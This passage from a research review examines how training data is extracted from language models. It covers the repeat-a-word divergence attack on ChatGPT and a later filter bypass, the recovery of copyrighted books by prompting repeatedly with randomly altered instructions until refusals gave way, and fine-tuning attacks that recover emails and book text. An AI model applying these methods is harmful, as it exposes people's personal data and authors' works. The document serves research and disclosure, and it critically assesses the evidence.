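In ordinary use, other text usually comes before the prefix. Many chatbots, for example, search a set of documents and put the most relevant ones in front of the user's question, and some earlier research suggested that this reduces leakage. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, by Ali Satvaty and colleagues, tested the idea on three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The study scored about 50,000 passages of web text under three conditions: with the prefix alone, with the most closely related document from a collection of 67,655 in front of it, and with the least related document in front of it.

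The length of the prefix mattered far more than the document. In Llama 3 8B, 116 passages counted as extractable from a 32-token prefix alone and 659 from a 128-token prefix. Adding the related document changed these figures to 95 and 672. The document also had less effect on which passages were extractable when the prefix was longer. Of the passages that were extractable in at least one condition, with the document or without it, 72 percent were extractable in both at the shorter length and 91 percent at the longer. Nearly all the passages that changed status were close to the threshold for extractability.

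Some passages became extractable only when a document was added to the prompt. Given the opening of Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn", which addresses the urn as a "foster-child of silence", Llama 3 8B had about a one in 1.7 billion chance of continuing the poem exactly. The chance rose to about one in 6,700 when the opening was preceded by a document that included a forum question about a word for people who love silence. A test that uses only bare prefixes would miss this passage.

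The counts are less reliable than the comparison. Satvaty and colleagues set the threshold at about one in nine million, far lower than the one for the books, and a model could complete some of their examples without having memorized them. One is a series of website error messages for lines 600, 602 and 604 of a program. Another is a forum post that repeats itself, so the prefix already contains the continuation. The study is still good evidence that putting documents in front of a prompt doesn't stop a model from reproducing strongly memorized text.

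### Email addresses and phone numbers

An attacker looking for personal data may have part of the page where it appeared, or only a name. *Private Memorization Editing* (2025) bases its tests on these two attackers. The difference in how much data they extract is large in every experiment that has measured it.

The better-informed attacker can use ordinary prefix prompting. For *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) collected 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (which identify devices on the internet) from the Pile. They checked each by hand because automatic searches produce many false hits. For example, 2147483647, a common limit in computer programs, looks like a Dallas phone number. They then prompted Pythia models with up to 80 tokens of the text before each item, using greedy decoding.

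The 6.9-billion-parameter model completed 13.6 percent of the items exactly, and even a 160-million-parameter model completed 2.7 percent. The larger model reproduced 19.6 percent of the email addresses, 14.2 percent of the IP addresses and 3.3 percent of the phone numbers, or 4.9 percent for phone numbers written with the country code. The two phone number rates are rough because they rest on six successes among 142 numbers. The model reproduced area codes about five times as often as full numbers. An area code may reveal where someone lives, but it is also easier to guess from the surrounding text.

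The main objection to experiments like this is that a model can often guess an email address it hasn't memorized if the preceding text contains the owner's name and the employer's website. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the target already appears in the prompt by dividing the length of the longest string of characters the two share by the target's length. They tested multilingual models of up to 13 billion parameters in 32 languages, prompting them with the 100 tokens before each target.

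The largest model correctly completed 1.08 percent of the email addresses and 0.23 percent of the phone numbers. On average, the prompt already contained 90 percent of the answer for the addresses it got right, compared with 50 percent for the ones it got wrong. For phone numbers, the figures were 85 and 18 percent. Many of the successful prompts included a fax number or extension that differed from the target by only a digit or two. When Luo and colleagues excluded prompts that contained half or more of the answer, the success rate for email addresses fell almost to zero.

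Their conclusion that earlier studies greatly overestimated how much personal data models memorize goes further than the evidence supports. A model may have memorized an address it could also have guessed, and excluding every guessable address removes those cases too. Scoring the real address against decoys, as with phone numbers, would keep them in.

The objection weakens the Pythia result for email addresses, because Subramani and colleagues didn't control for overlap. It weakens the result for IP addresses less, because they can't be worked out from a name, although the same address may appear several times on a page.

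### From a string to a person

An attacker who has only a person's name needs the model to connect that name to the person's data. According to Luo and colleagues, Jie Huang and colleagues distinguished in 2022 between memorization, in which a model reproduces personal data when given the text that preceded it in training, and association, in which it gives the data when prompted with the owner's name. They found that models were weaker at association. Luo and colleagues' newer results are consistent with this. When they used prompts built around a person's name, the 13-billion-parameter model gave the right email address in 0.06 percent of cases. It gave the right phone number 12 times, or in fewer than one in 10,000 cases.

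A model can expose people by recalling their personal data, even if it doesn't associate the data with the person it belongs to. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J only a blank email header. In 5,000 attempts, it produced an average of 374 different addresses that appear in the Enron emails in its training data. Addresses need to be checked against the data because a model asked to continue "please send an email to" will almost always write something in the right format. Even if an address matches, the model could have guessed it by combining a common name with a familiar company domain.

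A spammer can use a list of working email addresses without knowing whose they are. An email address also often contains its owner's name, which links it to a person, while a phone number doesn't. A stalker who starts from a name would therefore get very little from the models tested so far. But these models are small by 2026 standards, and memorization grows with size, so the low rates may not hold for the largest open models.

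### What the weights hold and what users see

High coverage of a novel is strong evidence about a model's weights, but it doesn't predict how much of the novel a chatbot would give a user. One reason is that a chatbot's software puts markers around the user's message and the model's reply, so a prefix appears as a message to answer instead of a passage to continue. When Satvaty and colleagues put their prefixes inside this format and kept the weights the same, measured extraction fell sharply in all three models, by much more than any added document had changed it.

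Unlike a chat user, anyone who downloads the weights can also run beam search and insert chapter headings, as the *Harry Potter* script did, and leave out the chat format. So when a company releases a model openly, good results in chat tests don't show that memorized text can't be extracted.

Hazardous knowledge has no natural prefix because there is no single original text to split. A tester could split a scientific paper, but the result would be a poor measure of how dangerous the model is. A model might recite the paper's introduction without being able to help with any practical step, or explain the method correctly in its own words without being able to complete a single sentence of the paper.

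The failed attempt to extract *Sandman Slim* is a harmless example of the second case. Llama 3.1 70B reproduced no identifiable passage from the novel, but Cooper and colleagues noticed that its output named the hero and another character. By the standards of prefix prompting, this was not a leak. But if the subject had been a dangerous technique, an output with the right facts in new words would have leaked it.

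## Attacks on deployed chatbots

Most methods that work on open models, including prefix prompting, fail on commercial chatbots, whose users can only send messages and read the replies. When Nasr and colleagues gave ChatGPT the start of a text about the BBC that it had memorized and asked it to continue, it replied that the information was incomplete.

They then asked the same model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to repeat and continue several thousand short snippets. Only 0.02 percent of the tokens it generated were part of a 50-token copy of known web text, compared with at least 0.85 percent for a related model that OpenAI had not trained for conversation. From these results, alignment seemed to have nearly solved the problem.

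### The divergence attack

In July 2023, while working on an unrelated paper, Milad Nasr noticed that ChatGPT behaved strangely when a prompt contained the same word several times. In the resulting attack, the user asks the chatbot to repeat one word forever. The model writes the word several hundred times, then stops and produces unrelated text that reads like a web page. Nasr and colleagues call this divergence. Most of the text is nonsense, but some is copied from the training data. The attack made the model output memorized text about 150 times as often as the snippets did. According to *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, the researchers' summary of the work, more than 5 percent of the output was copied in the strongest configuration.

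OpenAI keeps its training data secret, so the researchers checked the output against nine terabytes of text merged from four public collections of training data. They built an index of every position in this text, sorted by the words that follow it, so that a program can look up a phrase much as a person finds a word in a dictionary. They counted an output as memorized if it shared at least 50 consecutive tokens with the merged text. Building the index and running the searches took one large server three weeks.

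When the researchers searched Google by hand for 494 outputs, they found 150 on the web, but the check against the index had identified only 70. Even a bigger index could confirm only text that was already public, so if ChatGPT had emitted a private document, the check would have classed it as invented.

The attack yielded more than 10,000 different memorized passages for $200 in fees. The longest was a website's terms of service, at over 4,000 characters. Others included the whole of "The Raven", paragraphs from novels, the abstract of an article in *Nature* and a bitcoin address, a random string that a model could not produce by chance. Over 93 percent of the passages turned up only once, a sign that many more remained to be found. A standard statistical method gave an estimate of at least 1.5 million memorized sequences of 50 tokens. Nasr and colleagues thought the total was more likely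 hundreds of millions, or about a gigabyte of text, but that figure assumes ChatGPT would keep yielding new passages at the same rate as an open model they had sampled far more heavily.

The researchers examined 15,000 outputs and found memorized personal data in 16.9 percent of them. Of the outputs that appeared to contain personal data, 85.8 percent contained real data. The researchers defined personal data broadly, counting names, birthdays, social media handles and web addresses as well as phone numbers and email addresses. The paper describes data on "dozens of individuals", so the 16.9 percent figure is a poor measure of how many people the attack exposed.

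### Why repetition had this effect

In one of their speculative explanations, Nasr and colleagues suggested that ChatGPT memorized so much text because it was trained for so long. Companies that serve a model to millions of people save money by training a smaller model for longer, and because good text is limited, this may mean repeating the same documents many times. In a test on open models, more passes over the data led to more extraction.

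Another possible explanation for how repetition disrupts the chatbot's behaviour is that a long run of one word acts like the special marker placed between documents in a training sequence. Text before the marker doesn't help predict what comes after it, so the model learns to start afresh at each marker. OpenAI prevents users from typing the marker into a prompt, but repetition may have a similar effect inside the network. The researchers tested this on LLaMA 7B, an open model that also diverges. As the repetitions accumulated, the model's internal representation of the word became increasingly like that of the marker, which did not happen with ordinary text. But LLaMA 7B emitted no training data when it diverged, so the similarity can explain the divergence but not the leak of training data.

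It also does not explain why the attack worked only with words that the model processes as a single token. In the sister model, the probability of repeating such a word again fell from 90 percent to below 0.1 percent after about 250 repetitions. For words of two or three tokens, it stayed above 99 percent after several thousand repetitions.

A later study, *Retracing the Past* (2025), found that just before memorized text appeared, the model was highly uncertain about the next token for a run of consecutive tokens. When the model drifted into nonsense instead, the uncertainty was usually lower or briefer. This fits the idea that the model is starting a new document, since almost anything can open one.

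### Blocking the prompt

The researchers sent OpenAI a draft on August 30, 2023, and published it on November 28, after the usual 90-day wait. By then OpenAI was filtering out prompts that repeated a single token. In December, 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’* reported that ChatGPT flagged the request as a violation of its terms.

These measures protected OpenAI's own service better than they protected the model. A reporter for The Decoder tried the attack when the paper came out and described the results in *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data*. Through OpenAI, GPT-3.5 repeated the word without leaking anything, but on Microsoft's Azure cloud it still broke off into other text, which the reporter could not confirm was training text. *Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024) describes how security engineers at Dropbox got past OpenAI's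 filter in January 2024 with a variant of the attack and extracted memorized text from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI blocked the variant within five days of their report.

*Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* distinguishes an exploit from the vulnerability behind it. The exploit was a prompt asking the model to repeat a word, which a filter can block. The filter would not fix the vulnerability, which was that the model had memorized training data and could be pushed out of its chatbot behaviour.

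Nasr and colleagues also tested how well alignment had hidden the memorized text. They took the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted, gave ChatGPT all but the last 50 tokens of each and asked for the rest. ChatGPT completed only 3.5 percent of them exactly, although it had produced all of them under the attack. The sister model completed 75 percent. An auditor who tested only the chatbot with ordinary prompts would have missed nearly all of this memorization, so the researchers recommend testing the base model as well.

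A model can diverge often without leaking much memorized text. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports Google's test of the attack on its own models, in which the Gemini 2.5 family diverged in about 59 percent of attempts. Only about 0.2 percent of the resulting text was memorized, and none of the memorized text contained personal information. Google also found that these models memorized less than their predecessors, which may explain why they leaked little even though the prompt still made them diverge. But a low rate across random output is weak evidence about how much of a particular famous book can be extracted, and outsiders soon extracted most of a novel from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

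Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) later added an attack based on fine-tuning in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*. As Cooper points out, fine-tuning changes the model, so the attacked model is no longer the one the public uses.

### Asking for a whole book

An attacker cannot aim the divergence attack at a particular text. Ahmed and colleagues used a much simpler two-phase method to test whether someone could extract a chosen book from a commercial model.

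In the first phase, a probe, the researchers sent the model the beginning of a book's opening passage, usually a sentence or two long, and told it to continue word for word. The probe succeeded if one unbroken run of words in the reply covered at least 60 percent of the rest of the passage. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied straight away. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers sent randomly altered versions of the instruction, up to 10,000 per book, until one worked.

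In the second phase, the researchers repeatedly asked the model to continue, without supplying any more of the book's text, until it refused, it output a notice that the book had ended, or they reached a fixed limit on requests. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, this phase took 480 requests with Claude, 171 with Gemini and 52 with Grok.

They tried thirteen books, including two in the public domain, and chose most of them because Llama 3.1 70B had memorized them heavily. As a negative control, they added a novel published in July 2025, after all four models had been trained. The probe failed with every model on both that novel and Courtney Milan's romance *The Duchess War*.

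### How nv-recall counts a copy

Ahmed and colleagues score the output by near-verbatim recall, or nv-recall, so that small slips don't break a good copy into fragments. A program first finds the runs of words that the output and the book have in common, in the same order. It joins neighbouring runs if no more than two words separate them and discards any result shorter than 20 words. It then joins what is left across gaps of up to ten words and discards everything shorter than 100 words. In both rounds, the gap must be about the same length in the book and in the output. The score is a simple fraction:

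nv-recall = matching words in the remaining passages / words in the whole book

Words in the gaps between fragments do not count. In one passage of *Frankenstein*, six fragments joined into a stretch of 150 words, of which the 141 matching words counted.

The minimum of 100 words is nearly three times as long as the usual 50 tokens. Ahmed and colleagues set it so high because they did not know what the four models had been trained on, so claiming that a text had been extracted also meant claiming that it was in the training data. The score tends to undercount extraction because it excludes accurate passages shorter than 100 words and may miss text that the model reproduces out of order.

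### What came out, and at what cost

The table shows nv-recall for seven of the books.

| Book | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 95.8% | 76.8% | 70.3% | 4.0% |
| *Nineteen Eighty-Four* | 95.5% | 5.9% | 9.6% | 3.6% |
| *The Great Gatsby* (public domain) | 97.5% | 9.4% | 14.8% | Not run |
| *The Hobbit* | 70.2% | 5.2% | 7.2% | 2.0% |
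| *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire* | 35.6% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 32.6% | 1.0% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| *Beloved* | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The first row shows the paper's headline results. The corresponding figures in its detailed results are slightly lower, at 92.3, 74.0, 69.0 and 3.9 percent, but the difference is too small to matter here.

Claude reproduced four books almost in full, the fourth being *Frankenstein*. The other three models reproduced little of any book except the first *Harry Potter*. Even a low percentage can be a lot of text. The 4.0 percent from GPT-4.1 is about 3,200 words, and Gemini's longest near-verbatim passage of *Harry Potter* was 9,070 words.

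The scores in the table are not a ranking of how much the models have memorized, because Ahmed and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each model and report a single run per book. GPT-4.1 also scored low largely because it always refused to continue at some point, usually around the end of the first chapter. When the researchers restarted at each chapter and retried after refusals, they extracted more. The same request could fail several times and then succeed a few minutes later. In an informal trial on the ChatGPT website, they obtained the first four chapters of *The Great Gatsby*, which they could not reliably get through the programming interface.

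A refusal that depends on chance offers little protection against an attacker who keeps trying. GPT-4.1 stopped refusing after 5,179 attempts for *Harry Potter*, but after only 24 for *The Hobbit*.

Although Gemini needed no jailbreak, Google's service sometimes returned an empty reply in early runs, with a link to its rules against reciting copyrighted material. The researchers reduced these interruptions by changing the settings and rewording the request. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro refuses to produce long excerpts from copyrighted works when asked directly. Both findings may be right, because the safeguard may depend on whether the user asks for an excerpt or for the next few lines of a story.

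For *Harry Potter*, the second phase cost $119.97 with Claude, $8.16 with Grok, $2.44 with Gemini and $1.37 with GPT-4.1. Claude was expensive because each request sent back the text generated so far, so the run used about 29 million input tokens to obtain 118,000 output tokens. The most expensive Claude run, at $189.20, recovered only 2 percent of *Beloved*. The Gemini figure does not include the other runs the researchers needed to find settings that worked. All their Gemini runs on *Harry Potter* together cost $171.26.

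Much of the remaining output was not extracted text. In a sample from GPT-4.1's continuation of *A Game of Thrones*, the characters and events came from the opening scene, but the sentences were new. The researchers saw similar material from all four models but did not measure it. Nv-recall does not count such text, although copyright can protect more than exact wording.

### The developers' response

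Ahmed and colleagues ran their tests from mid-August to mid-September 2025 and notified Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI on September 9. They report that the first three acknowledged the message. By November 29, Anthropic had withdrawn Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat interface, but the paper does not connect this with the disclosure. When the 90-day disclosure period ended on December 9, the procedure still worked on some of the systems. They published the paper in January 2026.

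Newer models have replaced all four. No similar test of models released in 2026 appears to have been published, so the results show what was possible in 2025 but not whether the procedure would work on today's chatbots. Newer safeguards may stop the procedure without removing the books from the weights.

### Who could use these attacks

Someone who wants a particular novel would use repeated continuation, which needs only the title and the opening lines. But extracting the near-complete copy of *Harry Potter* cost far more than buying the book, and the cheap copy lacked about a quarter of the text. The method is more useful to a publisher who wants to prove that a model has memorized a work. The divergence attack would suit neither purpose, because the user can't choose which book the model quotes.

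Neither attack would help a stalker much. Divergence produced real contact details and required no prior knowledge, but the attacker could not choose whose details appeared. That could suit a spammer, who can use any working address. To extract a particular person's number by continuation, a stalker would need the text immediately preceding it in the training data, and anyone who has that page probably has the number already.

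Neither attack is well suited to someone seeking dangerous technical help. Text from a random place in the training data is unlikely to answer a specific question, and continuation only reproduces a document that the attacker can already identify. Repeated attempts are a more serious concern, because a chatbot that eventually reproduces a novel after refusing might also eventually provide hazardous knowledge.

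## Fine-tuning experiments

AI companies sell fine-tuning so that customers can adapt a commercial model to their own documents, but attackers can use the same service. In fine-tuning extraction, the attacker trains the model on new examples and then prompts the altered model for content from its original training. The new examples must not contain that content, or the model could repeat what the attacker just supplied.

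### Why further training can undo alignment

Alignment training isn't designed to erase particular texts from a model's weights, so a little fine-tuning may be enough to make the model output them. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples could compromise a model's safety training, and that even harmless data could weaken it. Attackers can also use fine-tuning to restore hazardous knowledge that a developer has tried to remove.

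Meta published both the base and aligned versions of Llama 3.1 405B, which allows a direct comparison. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Xinyue Liu and colleagues measured how much of several books each version could reproduce, counting every match of five or more words. The base model reproduced up to 92.0 percent of a book, and its longest match was 2,680 words. The aligned model reproduced 10.5 to 24.5 percent. After Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the aligned model on novels by Haruki Murakami, it reproduced 49.7 to 80.3 percent of books by other authors. The same pattern held for two French novels, although the fine-tuning data were entirely in English. Counting matches as short as five words inflates all these percentages, but chance can't explain a match of 2,680 words, and the model can't have learned other authors' books from Murakami's novels.

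Nobody outside OpenAI can compare ChatGPT with its base model in this way. Nasr, Rando and colleagues instead used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to turn ChatGPT back into a model that simply continues text. They then prompted it with random text or the openings of documents, and counted only matches of at least 50 tokens. According to Cooper, a co-author, the recovered passages included parts of *New York Times* articles.

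### From plot summaries to passages

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (March 2026) reported that fine-tuned commercial models could reproduce up to 85 to 90 percent of a copyrighted book from descriptions of its plot, without any of its text in the prompt. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 81 books by 47 authors.

The researchers cut books into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o summarize each one. Each summary was about half as long as its excerpt and followed the same order. They then trained the models to expand the summaries into the original excerpts, in the author's style. Writing assistants for novelists perform a similar task, so a provider would have little reason to find the training suspicious.

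Liu and colleagues tested the model with summaries of books kept out of the fine-tuning data, generating 100 outputs per summary. Thirty of the test books were by authors whose other books the model had been fine-tuned on. The other 51 were by 32 different authors, and the model tested on them had been fine-tuned only on Murakami's work.

A program then looked in each output for runs of five or more words that also appeared anywhere in the book. It removed any part of a match that shared a five-word phrase with the summary, and kept what was left if it was still at least five words long. Pooling the matches from all the outputs gave the book's coverage:

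coverage = words of the book inside at least one remaining match / all words of the book

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o averaged 7.4 percent coverage and never reproduced more than 26 words in a row. After fine-tuning, the three models averaged 35.2 percent on books by the author they had trained on. When trained on Murakami, they averaged 48.5 percent on books by other authors. The second average is probably higher because that group has more bestsellers. Coverage rose with the number of ratings a book had on Goodreads. The longest match in a single output was more than 460 words.

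The choice of training author made little difference. Five randomly chosen pairs of training and test authors gave similar results, and so did training on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are in the public domain. A provider that screened customers' training data for copyrighted books would therefore miss this attack.

Fine-tuning on machine-written children's stories worked much less well. GPT-4o reached 72.3 percent coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* after training on Murakami, with a longest match of 425 words, but only 19.4 percent after training on the synthetic stories, with a longest match of 18 words. Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning works by reconnecting a model with text from its original training, which would have included Woolf but not the synthetic stories. Cooper points out, however, that after training on the synthetic stories, Gemini still produced a match of 64 words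 and DeepSeek one of 90. Familiar training text therefore seems to help a great deal but not to be strictly necessary.

The table shows how far apart coverage and long matches can be.

| Book | Model | Coverage | Longest match in one output | Matches over 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Coraline* | GPT-4o | 91.9% | 394 words | 249 |
| *Sapiens* | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.1% | 445 words | 1,379 |
| *A Game of Thrones* | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 72.1% | 452 words | 1,510 |
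| *Never Let Me Go* | GPT-4o | 60.8% | 225 words | 117 |
| *The Love Hypothesis* | GPT-4o | 43.0% | 17 words | 0 |
| *Conversations with Friends* | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.5% | 19 words | 0 |

### Five words or fifty

In September 2026, after prospective plaintiffs asked about citing the paper in lawsuits, Cooper published a long critique of its coverage figures and the copyright claims based on them. Cooper accepts that the longest matches are genuine extraction and thinks it very plausible that fine-tuning could reveal huge amounts of memorized text.

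A five-word match is far shorter than the roughly 37 words that researchers usually require. A model that has never seen the book might well write a phrase such as "two cups on the table", which could turn up in any novel. The scoring procedure makes such chance matches more likely to count. For each book, the model writes about a hundred times as much text as the book contains, and a phrase it produces once counts everywhere it occurs in the book. The program also splits contractions, so "don't" counts as two words. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, Cooper found coverage of 20 to 51 percent but no match longer than 20 words between an output and the excerpt it was based on.

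Cooper also objected that the paper didn't report how long the matches were. The current version reports their lengths and assigns each covered word to the longest match that contains it.

| Length of the match | Share of coverage, trained on Murakami | Share of coverage, trained on the same author |
|---|---|---|
| 5–9 words | 76.6% | 89.8% |
| 10–19 words | 11.7% | 6.7% |
| 20–49 words | 6.1% | 1.8% |
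| 50 words or more | 5.6% | 1.7% |

These figures largely support the objection. Average coverage in the Murakami experiment is 48.5 percent, but matches of 50 words or more make up only about 2.7 percent of a typical book. Adding all the matches of 20 to 49 words brings the total to 5.7 percent. The usual 37-word minimum would give a result between the two, roughly a tenth of the average that Liu and colleagues report. For books by the same author, it would be about 1 percent.

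But the original claim holds up surprisingly well for a few books. In GPT-4o's output, matches of 50 words or more cover 68.9 percent of *Coraline* and 43.6 percent each of *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*. In Gemini's output, they cover 41.6 percent of *Sapiens*. Much like the open models, the fine-tuned models had memorized some books heavily and most lightly.

### Help from the summaries

Short matches are also a problem because the prompt may supply their words. A summary names the characters, gives the events in order and often borrows distinctive phrases from the original. The program removes phrases of five or more words that also appear in the summary, but a model can use the same words in a slightly different order. In an invented example from Cooper, the summary says that a hobbit named Frodo and a companion, Sam, decided one night to go down to the marsh. The model writes "Frodo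 and Sam went down to the marsh", which matches eight words of the imagined book. The program counts these eight words, although the summary supplied nearly all of them.

According to Cooper, the published code also instructs GPT-4o to use every sentence of the summary in order and skip no detail, which the paper doesn't mention. This instruction makes accidental reconstruction more likely.

Liu and colleagues checked whether summaries that shared more with their excerpts led to longer matches. Across 73,170 combinations of excerpt and model, they found almost no correlation between the length of the longest match and any of four measures of overlap. This is some evidence against leakage, but if every summary revealed roughly the same amount, leakage would raise all the scores without producing a correlation. The test also used only the longest match for each excerpt, while most of the coverage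 comes from the shortest matches.

A better reply is that the models often reproduced a passage from a different part of the book than the one summarized. Such passages made up 39.9 percent of GPT-4o's matches of more than 20 words, 21.1 percent of Gemini's and 14.3 percent of DeepSeek's. One excerpt of Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children* appeared in response to 23 different summaries. A summary of one scene can't supply 20 consecutive words of another, so these matches must come from the model. A novelist using a fine-tuned writing assistant could therefore receive someone else's published sentences without having asked for that scene or knowing where they came from.

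### The missing control

Liu and colleagues could have tested for both common phrases and leaked words by running the whole procedure, including the summaries and fine-tuning, on a book published after the models were trained. Cooper considers the lack of this negative control a serious flaw, and the current version of the paper still doesn't include it.

The paper does include two weaker controls. When Liu and colleagues compared pairs of unrelated books, an average of 0.9 percent of one book matched the other. When they compared a book with the text that a fine-tuned model had generated for an unrelated book, coverage averaged 11.1 percent. The second control measures how many common phrases turn up by chance in 100 rounds of output. But its prompts described the unrelated book, so it can't detect words leaked by summaries of the book under test.

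A change of style can also affect the score. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o averaged only 7.4 percent even with summaries of the right books, perhaps because its ornate default prose has little in common with most novels. A fine-tuned model writing about the wrong book scored 11.1 percent. Some of the increase after fine-tuning must therefore come from prose that sounds more like a novel. Cooper raises the same possibility about the comparison with synthetic stories. GPT-4o scored 20.1 percent on Philip Roth's *Portnoy's Complaint*, with no match of more than 20 words. That is about what it scored on *The Handmaid's Tale* after training on synthetic stories, and it is not evidence that the model memorized a fifth of Roth's novel.

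### What a fine-tuned copy would cost

Liu and colleagues suggest that users could extract substantial portions of books "with little effort" and that the results could replace the originals. The paper doesn't say what the experiments cost, though Cooper had raised the omission with its lead author before publication. Cooper estimates that the three models generated more than 24,000 books' worth of text in total, and that GPT-4o's share cost about $11,500 to generate at OpenAI's discounted rate, plus about $300 for fine-tuning. That is roughly $140 per book targeted, far more than the price of a paperback.

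The buyer wouldn't get a readable book for that money either. The matching phrases are scattered through thousands of outputs, often out of order and mixed with text the model made up. Someone would need the original to recognize the real phrases and put them in sequence. They would also need it to write the summaries, since Liu and colleagues tested only summaries made from the text itself. The method they used therefore doesn't produce a substitute for the book.

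A publisher who wants to prove memorization need not worry much about cost or disorder, because one unbroken match of several hundred words is convincing evidence wherever it appears in the output. The paper's evidence supports its claim that fine-tuning a model on one author's books can make it reproduce long passages by other authors that it did not reproduce before fine-tuning, but not its claim that commercial models have memorized most of a typical tested book.

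Liu and colleagues found that the three models covered much the same books and even the same words, and attribute this to shared training data. That explanation is plausible but weaker than it looks, because all three models received the same summaries, and leaked or common phrases would also produce agreement.

The researchers also argue that the models were trained on complete books, probably pirated, and not just on quotations from the web. About 90 percent of the extracted passages longer than 150 words were missing from two huge collections of web text, but only about 13 percent were missing when the researchers ignored differences in capitalization and punctuation. Eighty of the 81 books appear in at least one of two well-known pirate collections, so complete copies were available, but this doesn't show that any of the companies used them.

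### Email addresses that seemed forgotten

Fine-tuning can also recover personal data. In 2024 Xiaoyi Chen and colleagues presented an attack called Janus, in which the attacker fine-tunes a model on a few real pairs of names and private details from its training data. The model then becomes better at supplying the same kind of detail about other people. The attack is limited because the attacker must already have some genuine private records.

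Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sleeping Secrets*, tried to do without them. They began with models that had learned names and email addresses from the Enron emails, and trained them further on unrelated Wikipedia text until they recalled fewer of 100 target addresses. The attack on these models has three steps:

1. Ask the model for people's email addresses and collect its answers, right or wrong.
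2. Keep the 50 answers to which the model assigns the highest probability.
3. Fine-tune the model on those answers.

The attacker never checks whether an answer is correct, but the attack still raised the number of addresses recovered, out of 100 targets, by 6 to 21 across six models of 0.1 to 4 billion parameters. The largest gain was in GPT-2 Medium, from 42 to 63. Training on 50 real pairs instead, as in Janus, would have added only about three more. Picking answers at random from the model's guesses raised the number to 53, so about half of the gain came from practising the task.

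It seems odd that a model could recover facts by training on its own guesses. Li and colleagues explain it in terms of gradients, which describe how the model's error on a set of examples changes as each weight changes. Call the gradient for the target addresses *g*ₜ and the gradient for the training examples *g*ₛ. After one training step of size η, the change in the model's error on the targets has an upper limit:

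change in target error ≤ −η (*g*ₜ · *g*ₛ) + (βη² / 2) ‖*g*ₛ‖²

The constant β limits how fast the gradient can change. If the two gradients point in similar enough directions, the first term outweighs the second and the error on the targets falls, even though the examples included none of them. Fine-tuning on one set of addresses can therefore help the model produce another set that depends on the same weights. The inequality doesn't guarantee that the gradients will be similar, or that a smaller error will make the model give the right address.

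To check that the model wasn't being trained on the answers, Li and colleagues repeated the attack with names that weren't among the targets or anywhere else in the email data the models had learned. None of the model's guesses contained a target address. GPT-2 Medium still improved from 42 to an average of 57.3 addresses.

Their best experiment is the kind of control the book study lacked. They applied the weight changes from fine-tuning to a matching model that had never seen the 100 target addresses. That model got 13 right before the change, presumably by guessing, and 13 after it. The same changes added 21 correct addresses in the model that had seen the targets, so the gain must depend on what that model had learned earlier, not just on better guessing.

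The attack worked much less well when Li and colleagues paired names with random strings. This suggests that it depends partly on the regular form of email addresses, so it would probably recover fewer phone numbers. It also gained almost nothing on models that had undergone explicit unlearning. The attacker needs access to token probabilities as well as the ability to fine-tune the model.

### Leaks from the fine-tuning data

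When a clinic fine-tunes a model on its patients' messages, an attacker who uses the finished model may be able to extract those messages. Experiments with public data can't easily distinguish this risk from the leakage of pretraining data, because a model that reveals an Enron email address after fine-tuning may have learned it during pretraining.

*Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) avoided this by using invented personal data. Furukawa and Oprea took medical and legal questions from Reddit, assigned them to fictional people and added follow-up requests involving personal details, such as drafting an email to a doctor. They then fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on these conversations and tried to recover each person's city, email address and date of birth.

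Their attacker sees token probabilities and knows at least the person's name. The method first searches for likely answers, without discarding those that begin with an unlikely token too early. For cities and dates of birth, it then corrects for answers that the model would favour for anyone. It does this by comparing the probability of an answer *C* after a prompt about the person with its probability after a generic prompt such as "The date of birth is":

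score(*C*) = log P(*C* | prompt about the person) − log P(*C* | generic prompt)

With only a name and 50 guesses, the attack found the right email address for 15.9 percent of the people in the medical data. The rate was 7.9 percent before fine-tuning, so about half of the apparent leakage was guesswork. For cities, the rate rose from 11.1 to 15.7 percent, even though Furukawa and Oprea had excluded New York and Los Angeles, which the model output for almost everyone. Even an attacker who had a person's entire record except the personal details found only 2.6 percent of dates of birth.

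An attacker who knew only the kind of data sometimes did almost as well as one who knew about the person. When the prompt imitated the format of the medical conversations but gave only the target's name, the attack found 22.3 percent of cities. When the prompt used the target's own record without the personal details, it found 22.6 percent. Larger models also leaked more. For an attacker with five guesses and a short summary of the person's problem, fine-tuning added 13.8 percentage points to the success rate for email addresses in a 14-billion-parameter model, 4.8 points in a 7-billion-parameter model and nothing in a 3-billion-parameter model. Furukawa and Oprea also found leakage in a smaller test on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they could reach only through Google's interface. With 50 guesses, the success rate for email addresses rose from 5.5 to 13.2 percent.

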